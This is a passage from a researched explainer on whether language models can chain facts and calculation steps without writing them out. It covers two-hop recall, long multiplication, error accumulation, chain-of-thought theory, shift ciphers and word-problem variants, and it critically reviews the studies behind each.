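| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training |
| Isolated | Practised | Partial improvement, later in training |
| Practised | Isolated | Near chance |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance |

All the test pairs were new, so the network was not simply storing pairs. It could do the first lookup with a fact that it had never used in a combination, but it couldn't do the second lookup with such a fact.

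Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how the computation is split between layers. When the network answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only convert it into an output. For a two-hop question, the upper layers have to use the bridge entity to look up the second fact. They learn to do this only for facts that appear as the second hop in some training example.

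The researchers checked this by using a linear formula to predict the last layer's vector from layer 5's. The formula worked almost perfectly for single facts and clearly less well for two-hop questions, which require more computation in the upper layers.

They also repaired the failure in two ways. First, they trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, presented as internal vectors instead of tokens. Accuracy on the failing combinations rose substantially, although this extra training contained no two-hop examples. Separately, they made the top four layers share weights with the bottom four, so the network runs the same layers twice. It then generalised to all four kinds of combination, because the second lookup could use the same stored facts as the first.

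These repairs are strong evidence for the explanation in a small network, and they match what Biran and colleagues propose for large ones. They also suggest a narrower interpretation of the experiment with invented people. Each person's friends and enemies always come from that person's own group, so every two-hop question about the second group needs an isolated fact for its second lookup, which is where the symbolic network fails. A question about someone in the second group whose friend is in the first would show whether both people need to appear in combinations, or only the friend.

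Larger models behave in a compatible way. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reports experiments in which researchers fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts.

In this 2024 study, the models failed to join two invented facts but could join an invented fact with a real one. This fits the symbolic network if the real fact comes second, because ordinary text gives a model many chances to learn it.

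### Questions about several dates

Yu and colleagues tested whether open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters can combine dates they reliably recall. They used 390 questions, such as which of two events came first or what order four events happened in. A question's depth is the number of facts it requires, from 2 to 11. They counted a wrong answer as a failure only if the model recalled every required fact in all paraphrases and answered every sub-question correctly when asked separately.

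At depth 2, Qwen3-8B failed on none of 17 such questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3 of 25, and DeepHermes-3 on 9 of 19. All three models were 88 to 90% reliable on the single facts. At depth 8, the failure rates ranged from 81 to 100%.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Training on questions of depth 2 and 4 reduced failures at depth 4 from 70% to 25%, but failures at depth 8 fell only from 81% to 74%. In another version also trained on depth 8, failures at that depth fell to 36%. Yu and colleagues infer that practice at one depth transfers only weakly to others.

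The gains at the trained depths may come partly from memorised answers. The training sets contain 120, 210 and 300 questions, exactly as many as the benchmark has at those depths. If the researchers trained on the benchmark's own questions, only the results at untrained depths measure a general improvement.

The failure rates are also uncertain. When the researchers reviewed 251 apparent failures from two side experiments, they classed 70 as scoring or format artefacts. Another language model had judged the answers, and in a check of 225 of its decisions, it accepted only 56% of the answers that a human considered correct, and only 24% of those from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The check deliberately included many difficult cases, so the judge is probably more accurate overall, but the true failure rates could still be much lower than the reported ones.

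This study also doesn't measure two-hop lookup. The prompt allows one to four sentences of reasoning, so the models don't have to answer in a single pass. And they can recall the dates of two events independently, whereas looking up the performer's spouse requires identifying the performer first.

### What strong models do without written steps

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2026), provides the most informative measurements of newer models. One of its questions is who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The atomic number is 43, and George de Hevesy won the 1943 prize. Hardly any text would connect technetium with de Hevesy in this way, so a model is unlikely to have stored a link between them.

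The models had to answer immediately. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-fact questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning, so the questions are sound. In some runs, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
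| GPT-4, best setting | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, filler | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four hops. If Gemini 3 Pro knows the single facts about as well as Opus 4.5, its compositionality gap on two-hop questions is about 40% even with filler. The table shows results as of the turn of 2026, and stronger models have come out since.

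The Gemini results are less certain because the model's reasoning can't be switched off. To work around this, Greenblatt started the model's answer for it and counted any response that returned reasoning as wrong. Some hidden reasoning might have escaped this check, but he puts the chance that this caused a significant overestimate at a bit less than 10%.

The effect of filler tokens is hard to explain if models fail only because they run out of layers. Filler adds no layers, so the network was already deep enough for the questions it answers correctly only with filler. The extra positions might give the model several attempts at the same lookup, but these tests include no measurements of the models' internals that could confirm this.

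Models can recall two facts side by side much more easily than they can use a result for another lookup. One test is to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died. Leo Gao proposed it in January 2023, hypothesising that future models would continue to struggle with combining facts in sums like this. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got it right in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of such sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7%. But when it had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, it scored only 7.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 36%.

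In the second comparison, Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt. With the problem and tables repeated, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The model therefore has enough layers for at least three dependent lookups when it can read the facts from the prompt. It does worse when it has to recall them from its weights partway through the pass, as the timing explanation predicts.

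Models show a similar capacity to take several steps in a row in mathematics. In an earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt tested immediate answers to 907 mostly easy competition problems. Opus 4.5 solved 45% of them, and 51% with filler tokens or with the problem repeated. He rejected several better-known problem sets because the model solved 80 to 90% of the problems regardless of difficulty, which suggests that it had memorised the answers. On the new set, its accuracy fell smoothly as the problems got harder.

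He also generated random arithmetic expressions such as

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

where // means division rounded down. Five of the six operations here have to happen one after another. Opus 4.5 got about 47% of such expressions right, and 60% when the prompt repeated the problem ten times, while GPT-4 stayed at about 11% either way. The experiments on heuristic neurons covered only single operations, so they leave open how a model handles a chain like this in one pass. Greenblatt notes that filler and repetition may help only with arithmetic, even in the competition problems.

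### A general mechanism or familiar pairs?

Shortcuts for familiar pairs can't explain the technetium result, the switch from Austin to Sacramento, or the symbolic network's success on new combinations. A fully general mechanism that only needed more training also wouldn't easily explain why a network recalls some facts perfectly but never uses them successfully in the second step.

The evidence fits a mechanism in between, which can start from a wide range of first facts but can finish only with facts that the later layers also contain. This would take much less storage than linking every pair of facts. A model with 1,000 facts might need up to a million links to cover every pair, but only 1,000 extra copies to make every fact available for a second lookup. The mechanism is not an algorithm in the sense used so far, because it fails on many inputs of the right kind. But it is much more general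 than a rule for one combination, and the Dallas example suggests that models use it together with shortcuts.

The evidence that the limit applies to individual facts comes mainly from a small symbolic network, and the evidence from large models is only indirect. When Greenblatt restricted his two-hop questions to facts he considered more prominent, Opus 4 improved from 31% to 52%, as one would expect if later layers store often-used facts more reliably. But Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%, and the restricted set also included fewer kinds of questions.

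A better test would use questions that reach the same second fact from many different first facts. If the later layers contain some facts and lack others, a model should do consistently well or badly on each second fact, whichever first fact leads to it. If the model relies on stored pairs of facts, success should depend on the combination.

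## Multi-step tasks solved by matching familiar fragments

In a two-hop question, the second step uses the result of the first. Multiplying two three-digit numbers on paper takes nine one-digit products and several additions, all of them easy. A model that knew these steps and had a general way of combining them could also multiply four-digit or five-digit numbers.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Faith and Fate* that language models solve multi-step tasks by matching pieces of calculations that appeared in their training data and stringing them together. They call this linearised subgraph matching. A subgraph is one connected piece of a calculation, and "linearised" means written out as a line of text. A familiar piece plays much the same role as a heuristic neuron, but Dziri and colleagues infer its use from the models' outputs, without looking at activations.

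"Faith and Fate" tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 between January and May 2023, so its scores are out of date, though papers from 2026 still cite them. The models had three tasks: multiplying numbers of up to five digits, solving a logic puzzle in which clues determine who lives in which house, and choosing the numbers with the highest total from a list without taking two that are next to each other in the list. From the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5.

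### A calculation drawn as a graph

Dziri and colleagues describe each task as a computation graph. The nodes are the values in the calculation, and arrows lead from each step's inputs to its output. For long multiplication, they allow five kinds of step: multiplying two digits, adding, taking the last digit, taking the carry, and joining digits.

The graph for 7 × 49 starts with three nodes, 7, 4 and 9, and continues in four layers:

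1. Multiplying 7 by each digit of 49 gives 63 and 28.
2. Splitting each product into a last digit and a carry gives 3 and 6, and 8 and 2.
3. Joining the digits again gives the partial products 63 and 28.
4. Adding these, with 28 moved one place to the left, gives 63 + 280 = 343.

Splitting and rejoining the products is pointless here, but it is useful for 27 × 49 because the 6 carried from 7 × 9 is added to the next column.

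The depth of a graph is the length of its longest path from an input to the answer, which is four steps here. The width is the number of nodes in the most crowded layer, also four here, and it roughly measures how many values a model has to keep track of at once. Dziri and colleagues also use average parallelism, the number of nodes divided by the depth, which is 12/4 = 3.

The graph grows quickly with the length of the numbers. Two three-digit numbers need nine one-digit products, and two five-digit numbers need 25. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, explain why this makes multiplication harder for a network than addition. Before carrying, each column of a product is

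column t = sum of kᵢ × lⱼ over all i and j with i + j = t

where k and l are the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0. The middle column for two three-digit numbers adds up three products, whereas a column in an ordinary sum has only two digits and a carry. Number circles don't provide a shortcut either. A network can add two numbers on each circle separately, but to place their product on even one circle, it needs enough of the other circles to identify both numbers completely.

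### Near perfect up to the trained size

With no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right and ChatGPT got 55%. GPT-4 got only 4% of four-digit multiplications right, according to *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which quotes the same study. Adding a few solved problems to the prompt barely helped.

Dziri and colleagues tested whether models multiply poorly because they have seen too few examples in training. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, covering every size up to three digits by three and four digits by two. They held back a tenth of the problems for testing, and the model got nearly all of these right, so it was not just storing equations. Its accuracy dropped sharply on larger sizes, so it had not learned a general method of multiplication.

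Dziri and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on worked solutions, called scratchpads. The scratchpad for 35 × 90 shows 35 multiplied by each digit of 90, with every digit and carry written down, and then the partial products added together. This time the training problems went up to three digits by two. The model was again almost perfect on those sizes and failed on larger ones. They conclude that it had not learned the individual steps in a general form, even though every training example spelled them out.

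The scratchpad multiplies one digit at a time but adds all the partial products in a single line, so not every step is small. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model with about 10.6 million parameters that got the one-digit products and the zeros right and could add two numbers almost perfectly. It still scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication, because the format required it to add as many as nine numbers at once. Some of GPT-3's failures on larger multiplications may have a similar cause. Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of writing out the steps might work better.

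Another possibility was that GPT-3 needed more training. Some small networks fit their training data early but begin to succeed on new kinds of input only much later, which is called grokking. Dziri and colleagues continued training on plain multiplications for 420,000 steps, or 60 passes through the data, which cost $50,000. They also trained on scratchpads for 30,000 steps. Neither model improved on larger multiplications. The researchers allow that even longer training might have helped, although it would be an inefficient way to learn multiplication.

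They also considered whether GPT-3 failed because of how it splits numbers into tokens. They trained an older model, GPT-2-XL, from scratch on 90 million multiplications of up to four digits by four, with one token per digit. It could not solve the three-digit test problems. Because it failed even at a size it had trained on, this result gives little evidence about whether digit tokens help a model extend its method to longer numbers.

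The format of numbers seems to matter. Kreitner and colleagues trained small language models in which each number is a single token whose vector contains the number's binary digits. These models learned basic arithmetic, including multiplication, almost perfectly. The transformer architecture therefore probably doesn't prevent models from learning accurate multiplication, though learning it for a given range of numbers is easier than extending it to longer numbers.

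### Digits that a model can guess

Even when the models got a product wrong, they often got some of its digits right. Dziri and colleagues predicted which ones with a measure called relative information gain. If Y is a digit of the answer and X is some part of the question, then

relative information gain = [H(Y) − H(Y | X)] / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of Y, a measure of how uncertain its value is, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. The result is 0 if knowing X does not reduce the uncertainty about Y and 1 if X determines Y. The table gives values for multiplying two three-digit numbers.

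| Digit of the product | Known digits of the two numbers | Relative information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Last | Both last digits | 1.000 |
| Last | One last digit | 0.223 |
| First | Both first digits | 0.792 |
| First | One first digit | 0.199 |
| Second to last | Both last digits | 0.101 |
| Second | Both first digits | 0.088 |

For the two middle digits, no pair of input digits scores above 0.01.

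The product of 412 and 683 is 281,396. Its last digit must be 6, because 2 × 3 = 6. Its first digit must be 2 or 3, because the product lies between 400 × 600 = 240,000 and 500 × 700 = 350,000. A model can learn both rules without learning to multiply. These rules resemble the modulo and range heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in neurons.

As predicted, the models got the first and last digits right much more often than the whole product, and they were also good at predicting the number of digits and trailing zeros. But a model that ran the full procedure and made occasional mistakes would show a similar pattern. The last digit depends only on the product of the two numbers' last digits, while a middle digit depends on several products and the carries from other columns, so there are more chances for error.

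The task of choosing numbers from a list also has a shortcut. The value of the first number alone gives a relative information gain of 0.69 about whether to choose it, and the first three numbers together give about 0.97. A rule such as "choose a number if it is larger than its neighbours" therefore usually works, but it fails on 4, 5, 4, where the two 4s add up to more than the 5. All the models that Dziri and colleagues analysed were best at deciding about the first number.

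### Evidence for fragment matching

Dziri and colleagues tested whether the models relied on familiar parts of the graph. For each value a model wrote in its solution, they counted how often the part leading to that value appeared in the training data. For example, the part of 7 × 49 that produces 63 from 7 and 9 also appears in 7 × 89. On average, these parts were much more common in the training data when the model's final answer was right than when it was wrong. The same was true for the task of choosing numbers from a list.

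Part of this difference may come from the way they measured it. They took the pieces from the model's own solution, including its mistakes, and compared them with training solutions that are all correct. If a model writes 7 × 9 = 62, that piece can't match anything in the training data, and neither can any later piece that depends on it. Wrong answers would then contain fewer familiar pieces even if the model had used a general method and made one mistake. Comparing the pieces that each problem *requires* would avoid this.

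A correlation between familiarity and success would not prove that the model matches fragments, because practice also makes a general method more reliable, and the most common fragments may be the easiest. Dziri and colleagues note that they had no access to the models' activations and could not check which earlier text a model used at each step.

A second piece of evidence is that the scratchpad model's correct answers often followed incorrect steps. When it multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, which were larger problems than those in its scratchpad training, 82.3% of its correct final answers came after at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model had seen many of these multiplications, with their answers, in its original training text.

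There are 810,000 multiplications of this size, and ordinary text seems unlikely to contain many of them. The model could instead have worked out the answer partly inside the network, independently of what it wrote. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 also didn't match the way it got the answer. The scratchpad model failed on most problems larger than those it was trained on, so the 82.3% probably covers only a small number of answers. It is still good evidence that the written steps were not the whole calculation.

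Dziri and colleagues also sorted the errors into three types. In computing 7 × 49, writing 7 × 9 = 62 is a local error, because the inputs are right but the step is wrong. Adding 62 + 280 correctly to get 342 is a propagation error, because the step is right but one input is wrong. Writing 62 + 280 = 343 is a restoration error, because the step is wrong but gives the right value for 7 × 49.

Almost all values in the first layers were correct, but the share of correct values fell towards zero in deeper layers. Propagation errors were usually more common than local errors. Dziri and colleagues infer that the models can do single steps, perhaps from memory, but can't plan and combine them. However, propagation errors would outnumber local ones in almost any long calculation, because one early mistake makes every value that depends on it wrong. The restoration errors are more informative, because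 they were common in the puzzles and the list task, and a model that computed each value from the ones before it should rarely make them.

### How small errors add up

Dziri and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that success must fall as tasks get longer. They consider two cases.

In the first, a calculation has n independent parts, such as the rows of a long multiplication, and the model gets each one wrong with probability ε. All the parts are right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. If at least one is wrong, the final answer might still be right by coincidence. If the chance of that is at most c, then

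P(right answer) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ + c × [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]

If a model has a 1% chance of error on each of 100 parts, it gets every part right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 36.6%. That is its success rate if errors never lead to the right answer by coincidence, and if they do so 1% of the time, the rate rises only to 37.2%. Both rates assume that the model combines the parts without error, which favors the model.

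In the second case, every step works on the result of the previous one, as when a carry passes from column to column. Let sₙ be the probability that the result is right after n steps. There are two ways for this to happen. The result was right before and the model made no mistake, or it was wrong and the latest step put it right. If the chance of such a recovery is at most c,

sₙ ≤ (1 − ε)sₙ₋₁ + c(1 − sₙ₋₁) = (1 − ε − c)sₙ₋₁ + c

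This bound stops changing when sₙ and sₙ₋₁ are equal. Setting both to s gives s(c + ε) = c, so

s = c / (c + ε)

Since the first step is right with probability 1 − ε, repeating the inequality gives

sₙ ≤ c/(c + ε) + (1 − ε − c)ⁿ⁻¹ × [1 − ε − c/(c + ε)]

The second term shrinks exponentially as n grows, leaving c/(c + ε). In their informal summary, Dziri and colleagues write that the probability of a wrong answer "decreases exponentially", but their formulas correctly show that the probability of a right answer decreases.

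The table shows the highest possible success rate for an error rate of 1% per step.

| Chance of recovery per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90.5% | 39.2% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 90.9% | 56.6% | 50.0% |
| 9% | 93.5% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 50% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

Dziri and colleagues expect c to be much smaller than ε, because a step that starts from a wrong value rarely produces the right one by luck. This is reasonable for a model that never revisits earlier steps, but a model that checks its work can detect a mistake and redo the step, which also counts as recovery in a more general version of their result. If it has a 9% chance of fixing an outstanding error at each step, it takes about 11 steps on average to fix one, and its success rate levels off at 90% however long the task is. Most of the remaining failures come from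 recent errors that it hasn't caught yet, so a final check would help further.

The decline is therefore not inevitable. Dziri and colleagues recommend methods that let a model refine its answer, and they attribute its limited ability to recover from errors to the way it commits to each word before producing the next. Checking won't catch every error, though, because a model that consistently computes 7 × 8 as 54 will accept that step every time it checks.

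The argument that errors accumulate across steps applies to any method with occasional errors, including a person doing long multiplication by hand, so it can't show whether a model matches fragments or runs an algorithm. It also doesn't explain why accuracy dropped so sharply beyond the trained sizes. Multiplying three digits by two takes six one-digit products, and four digits by two takes eight. If a model got 99% of the smaller problems right and its error rate per product stayed the same, it should get about 98.7% of the larger ones right. The scratchpad model failed on most of them, so its individual steps must have become much less reliable on longer numbers. This loss of reliability is better evidence for fragment matching than the accumulation of errors.

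### Long multiplication in 2026

Current models are much better at multiplication, but their scores depend heavily on whether they can write out their steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that without written reasoning, most of the models tested get over 90% of three-digit products right, while five-digit products are still too hard for frontier models.

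Patil and colleagues required written steps and did not mention tools. In their tests, published in April 2026, the models they call frontier models scored above 50% for numbers of up to eight digits, and all seven models failed at 15 digits. The two best models, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 100% at eight digits, according to the appendix. Both are small models from 2024, so the results don't show what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

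Patil and colleagues also scored leniently, accepting any answer within 0.5% of the right one, so a model needed only the first few digits and the correct length. For one of their problems, 492,950,566,229,566 × 177,454,928,531,585, multiplying 493 by 177 and adding 24 zeros gives an answer within 0.25%. The 100% at eight digits therefore can't be compared with GPT-4's 59% at three digits, where every digit had to be right. The failure at 15 digits is more surprising, since even a rough estimate would have passed.

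The same study tested width and depth separately. To vary the width, Patil and colleagues asked for sums of one-digit products, such as 6 × 7 + 5 × 3 + 8 × 4. All seven models scored 100% with up to 12 products and 0% with 30, even though Qwen3 235B has about 30 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B. To vary the depth, they used chains of operations in which each step needed the previous result. Most models failed by the seventh step, and none got a chain of 12 steps right.

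A constant error rate per product can't explain the first result, because a rate that left 95% of answers right with 12 products would leave about 88% right with 30. Patil and colleagues attribute the collapse to a limit on how many values a transformer can hold at once, but a model that writes out its steps can keep a running total instead of holding 30 values. A cap on answer length could also make very different models fail at the same point. The study's exact thresholds are unreliable because some reported scores, such as 17% and 25%, are impossible with the stated 50 problems per level.

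Kreitner and colleagues tested stronger models more strictly, using numbers with up to 15 significant digits and requiring exact answers. They told the models not to use a calculator but couldn't verify that the commercial ones complied, so they treat those scores as upper bounds.

| Model | Amount of written reasoning | Exact products |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 14.2% |
| GPT-5 | Maximal | 97.8% |
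| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Minimal | 20.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Maximal | 42.2% |

These scores show that a strong model can get long multiplications exactly right, but they average over numbers of many different lengths, so they don't measure how often GPT-5 correctly multiplies two 15-digit numbers. Newer models have come out since.

Long multiplication of two 15-digit numbers takes 225 one-digit products. The scratchpads of Dziri and colleagues had about 250 tokens each, or roughly 40 per product when multiplying a three-digit number by a two-digit one. At that rate, 225 products would take about 9,000 tokens. That is within the 5,000 to 30,000 tokens that models use for a single hard calculation, although Kreitner and colleagues consider that range excessive.

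Longer numbers still cause more errors in newer models. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested three model families on a mix of number tasks, including arithmetic and comparisons. When inputs were longer than the benchmark's standard range, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 40.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 82.2% to 50.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 fell from 92.5% to 63.4% with minimal thinking, but only from 86.4% to 85.0% with more thinking. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its standard range is set by the benchmark rather than based on the models' training data.

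When a model can use tools, high accuracy on a multi-step task is no evidence that the network itself can combine the steps. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), models added pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% on longer numbers for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which only had to write a correct line of code because an ordinary program did the arithmetic.

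GPT-5's improvement from 14.2% to 97.8% is more informative if the model really did not use a calculator, because the two scores differ only in how much it reasoned. Dziri and colleagues concluded in 2023 that telling a model to write out its steps could not overcome the basic problem, but that conclusion no longer holds for multiplication. Their explanation could still be right for answers a model has to produce immediately.

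## What writing out the steps changes

A model that writes "7 × 9 = 63" no longer has to keep the 63 in its activations. The written tokens become part of its input, so the next forward pass can start from the result instead of the original question. Researchers call these intermediate steps a chain of thought.

In a single pass, early layers can't use what later layers compute, which is why Othello-GPT can't update its board move by move. Writing a token gets around this limit because the token is fed back into the first layer. Once a model has written "John Lennon" as the performer of "Imagine", its early layers can look up his spouse just as they would for a direct question. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can therefore take roughly L × T sequential steps. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits back to the first layer, so the model has to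 put its intermediate results into words or digits.

There is some evidence from inside models that they use text this way. Pan and colleagues describe "iteration heads", attention heads that attend to the latest written step to produce the next one, such as attending to "Step 4" to write "Step 5". They also describe neurons that track the current state of a problem and keep working when some written steps are missing or wrong.

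### What a fixed number of layers can't compute

Suppose a model has to say where five cups end up after somebody shuffles them by swapping two at a time. If it has to answer immediately, it must work out the final order with the same few dozen layers, whether there were ten swaps or ten thousand. Writing down the new order after every swap means that each step needs only the previous order and the next swap.

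The cups form a finite automaton, a system with a fixed number of states (here 120 possible orders) that changes state with each new input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that simulating every automaton on inputs of unlimited length is probably outside TC⁰, a class that contains every problem a transformer can solve in a single pass. For any fixed number of swaps, a large enough network could still track the cups in a single pass.

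How much the written steps add depends on how many there are. The table combines their results with those that Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) collect in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. In the table, n is the length of the input.

| Written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Any finite automaton, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
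| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Anything that a computer can compute |

For an input of 1,000 tokens, log n is about 10, so a sentence of reasoning adds little to what the network can do in principle.

The proof for the polynomial case builds a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Each token the transformer writes records what the machine wrote and which way its head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the moves so far to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there, and looks up what the machine wrote then.

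The difficulty is that attention computes averages, so after i moves the network has the position x only in the form x/i. Merrill and Sabharwal's solution is to take the vector

(x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i)

and scale it to length 1, which cancels the i. Position 2 gives (0.5, 0.25, −0.5, −0.25) after four moves and (0.2, 0.1, −0.2, −0.1) after ten, and both become the same vector after scaling. The dot product of two scaled vectors is 1 only if the positions are equal, so an attention head can use it to pick out the right earlier step.

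These proofs use an idealised form of attention and hand-chosen weights. They show what a transformer could do with enough tokens, but training may not produce weights like these.

### Adding up cues, one token at a time

A chain can be just as powerful when each step is much simpler than a transformer. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) studies linear predictors, which are about the simplest bags of cues there are. A linear predictor gives each input token a fixed weight for each possible next token, adds up the weights and outputs the token with the highest total.

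In one step, such a predictor can't even tell whether exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1. With one written token, c, it can:

c = 1 if a + b ≥ 2, otherwise 0

answer = 1 if a + b − 2c ≥ 1, otherwise 0

If both bits are 1, then c is 1 and the total in the second line is 0. If only one is 1, the total is 1. Malach proves that a linear predictor can imitate any circuit made of T such threshold rules by writing at most T tokens. Such circuits can carry out any computation, and their size grows only polynomially with the computation's running time.

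A chain can therefore carry out an algorithm even if each step only adds up cues. But the predictor has to learn which tokens to write, and Malach's theorem assumes training examples that spell out every intermediate token. More powerful steps shorten the chain but are harder to learn. To find whether an unknown subset of n bits contains an odd number of 1s, a predictor that can combine k bits at once needs about n/k tokens, but with the usual training methods, the difficulty of learning each step grows exponentially with k.

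Malach also trained a small attention-free network on fully worked multiplications of four-digit numbers. It got 96.9% of 1,000 new problems exactly right, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4 in an earlier test. The network had a separate token for each product of two digits, such as "3×5", so it could look up the result. The test problems were all the same length as the training problems, so this result doesn't show whether the network would have failed on longer numbers, as the GPT-3 models of Dziri and colleagues did.

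### Shift ciphers as a test of heuristic against procedure

The theory leaves open what language models do when they write out their steps. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) studied this in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* using shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW.

Decoding shift ciphers separates how hard a case is from how common it is. A shift of 12 means moving each letter further than a shift of 3, so a procedure that occasionally makes mistakes should do worse on it. A shift of 13 is harder still, but a model that relies on memory should do best on it because it is by far the most common shift online, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions.

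One study tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B on decoding seven-letter strings in which every letter had been shifted along the alphabet by the same amount, covering all 25 possible shifts. Some strings decoded to common words such as "mariner" and others to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". When GPT-4 answered immediately, its accuracy was zero at most shifts. Its accuracy averaged 32% when it wrote out the decoding one letter at a time.

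Both predictions came true. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and rose again towards 25. The final rise makes sense because moving 25 places back is the same as moving one place forward, so a shift of n takes the smaller of n and 26 − n moves. GPT-4 sometimes confused the two directions, and at shifts of 20 to 23 many of its letters were correct for a shift of 26 − n instead of n.

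The researchers also compared the letters that GPT-4 wrote with its final answers. Each row of the table covers 100 strings.

| Shift and type of string | All written letters right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 4, common words | 26% | 53% |
| 4, nonsense | 21% | 8% |
| 13, common words | 16% | 70% |
| 13, nonsense | 16% | 26% |

GPT-4 wrote the correct letters less often at shift 13 than at shift 4, but it gave the right answer more often. For 55 of the 100 common words, the answer was right although the written letters were not. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that for this familiar shift, the model can also get the answer directly from the coded text.

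Word probability also affects the final answer. After writing S, T, A and Z, a model may answer "STAY". This corrects the answer if the Z was a mistake but makes it wrong if the string really was STAZ, which accounts for the opposite effects on words and nonsense at shift 4. Word probability can't explain the 19 nonsense strings that GPT-4 got right at shift 13 after writing wrong letters. Those strings are unlikely to have appeared in training, so the model has probably stored the letter pairs for this shift (A with N, B with O, and so on).

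The familiar shift of 13 seems to help with the written letters as well. If each one-place move had the same chance of error, 26% accuracy at shift 4 would imply only about 1% at shift 13, but the table shows 16%. Memory may not be the only reason. Moving 13 places forward or back gives the same letter, so GPT-4 can't lose accuracy at this shift by confusing the directions.

Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the models combine memorisation with a noisy form of genuine reasoning. But a model using only heuristics would also become less accurate with larger shifts if it had 26 narrow rules, such as "before D comes C", and a limited ability to apply several of them in one pass. The disagreement is partly about words, because "apply the rule n times" is a short general procedure if it works for every n. Prabhakar and colleagues studied only outputs, so to settle the rest, researchers would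 have to look for the letter rules inside a network and find out what combines them.

When the researchers replaced the letters with numbers, GPT-4 solved the same task almost perfectly. It could evidently keep track of seven positions and subtract, so its errors with letters probably arise when it has to move a letter many places within one pass. When the researchers told it to think through each step but write an asterisk in place of the letter, accuracy fell to about what it was when the model answered immediately. The written letters therefore contain results that the model needs later.

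Other models perform better with meaningless tokens, as in the two-hop tests with filler. Pan and colleagues attribute such gains to extra computational depth, but tokens that are always the same do not carry a result back to the first layer.

### Word problems with changed details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar dependence on familiar material in grade-school word problems. They turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular benchmark, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models on these versions, with worked examples in the prompt.

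Gemma2-9B scored more than 12 percentage points higher on its best set of versions than on its worst, and the gap for Phi-3.5-mini was about 15 points. A slightly unreliable procedure would produce such a gap, though a flawless one would not. If a model had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 questions would typically be about 18 points apart.

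The direction of the change is better evidence of memorisation. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the scores on the new versions, perhaps because some of the originals were in the training data. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. But the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B.

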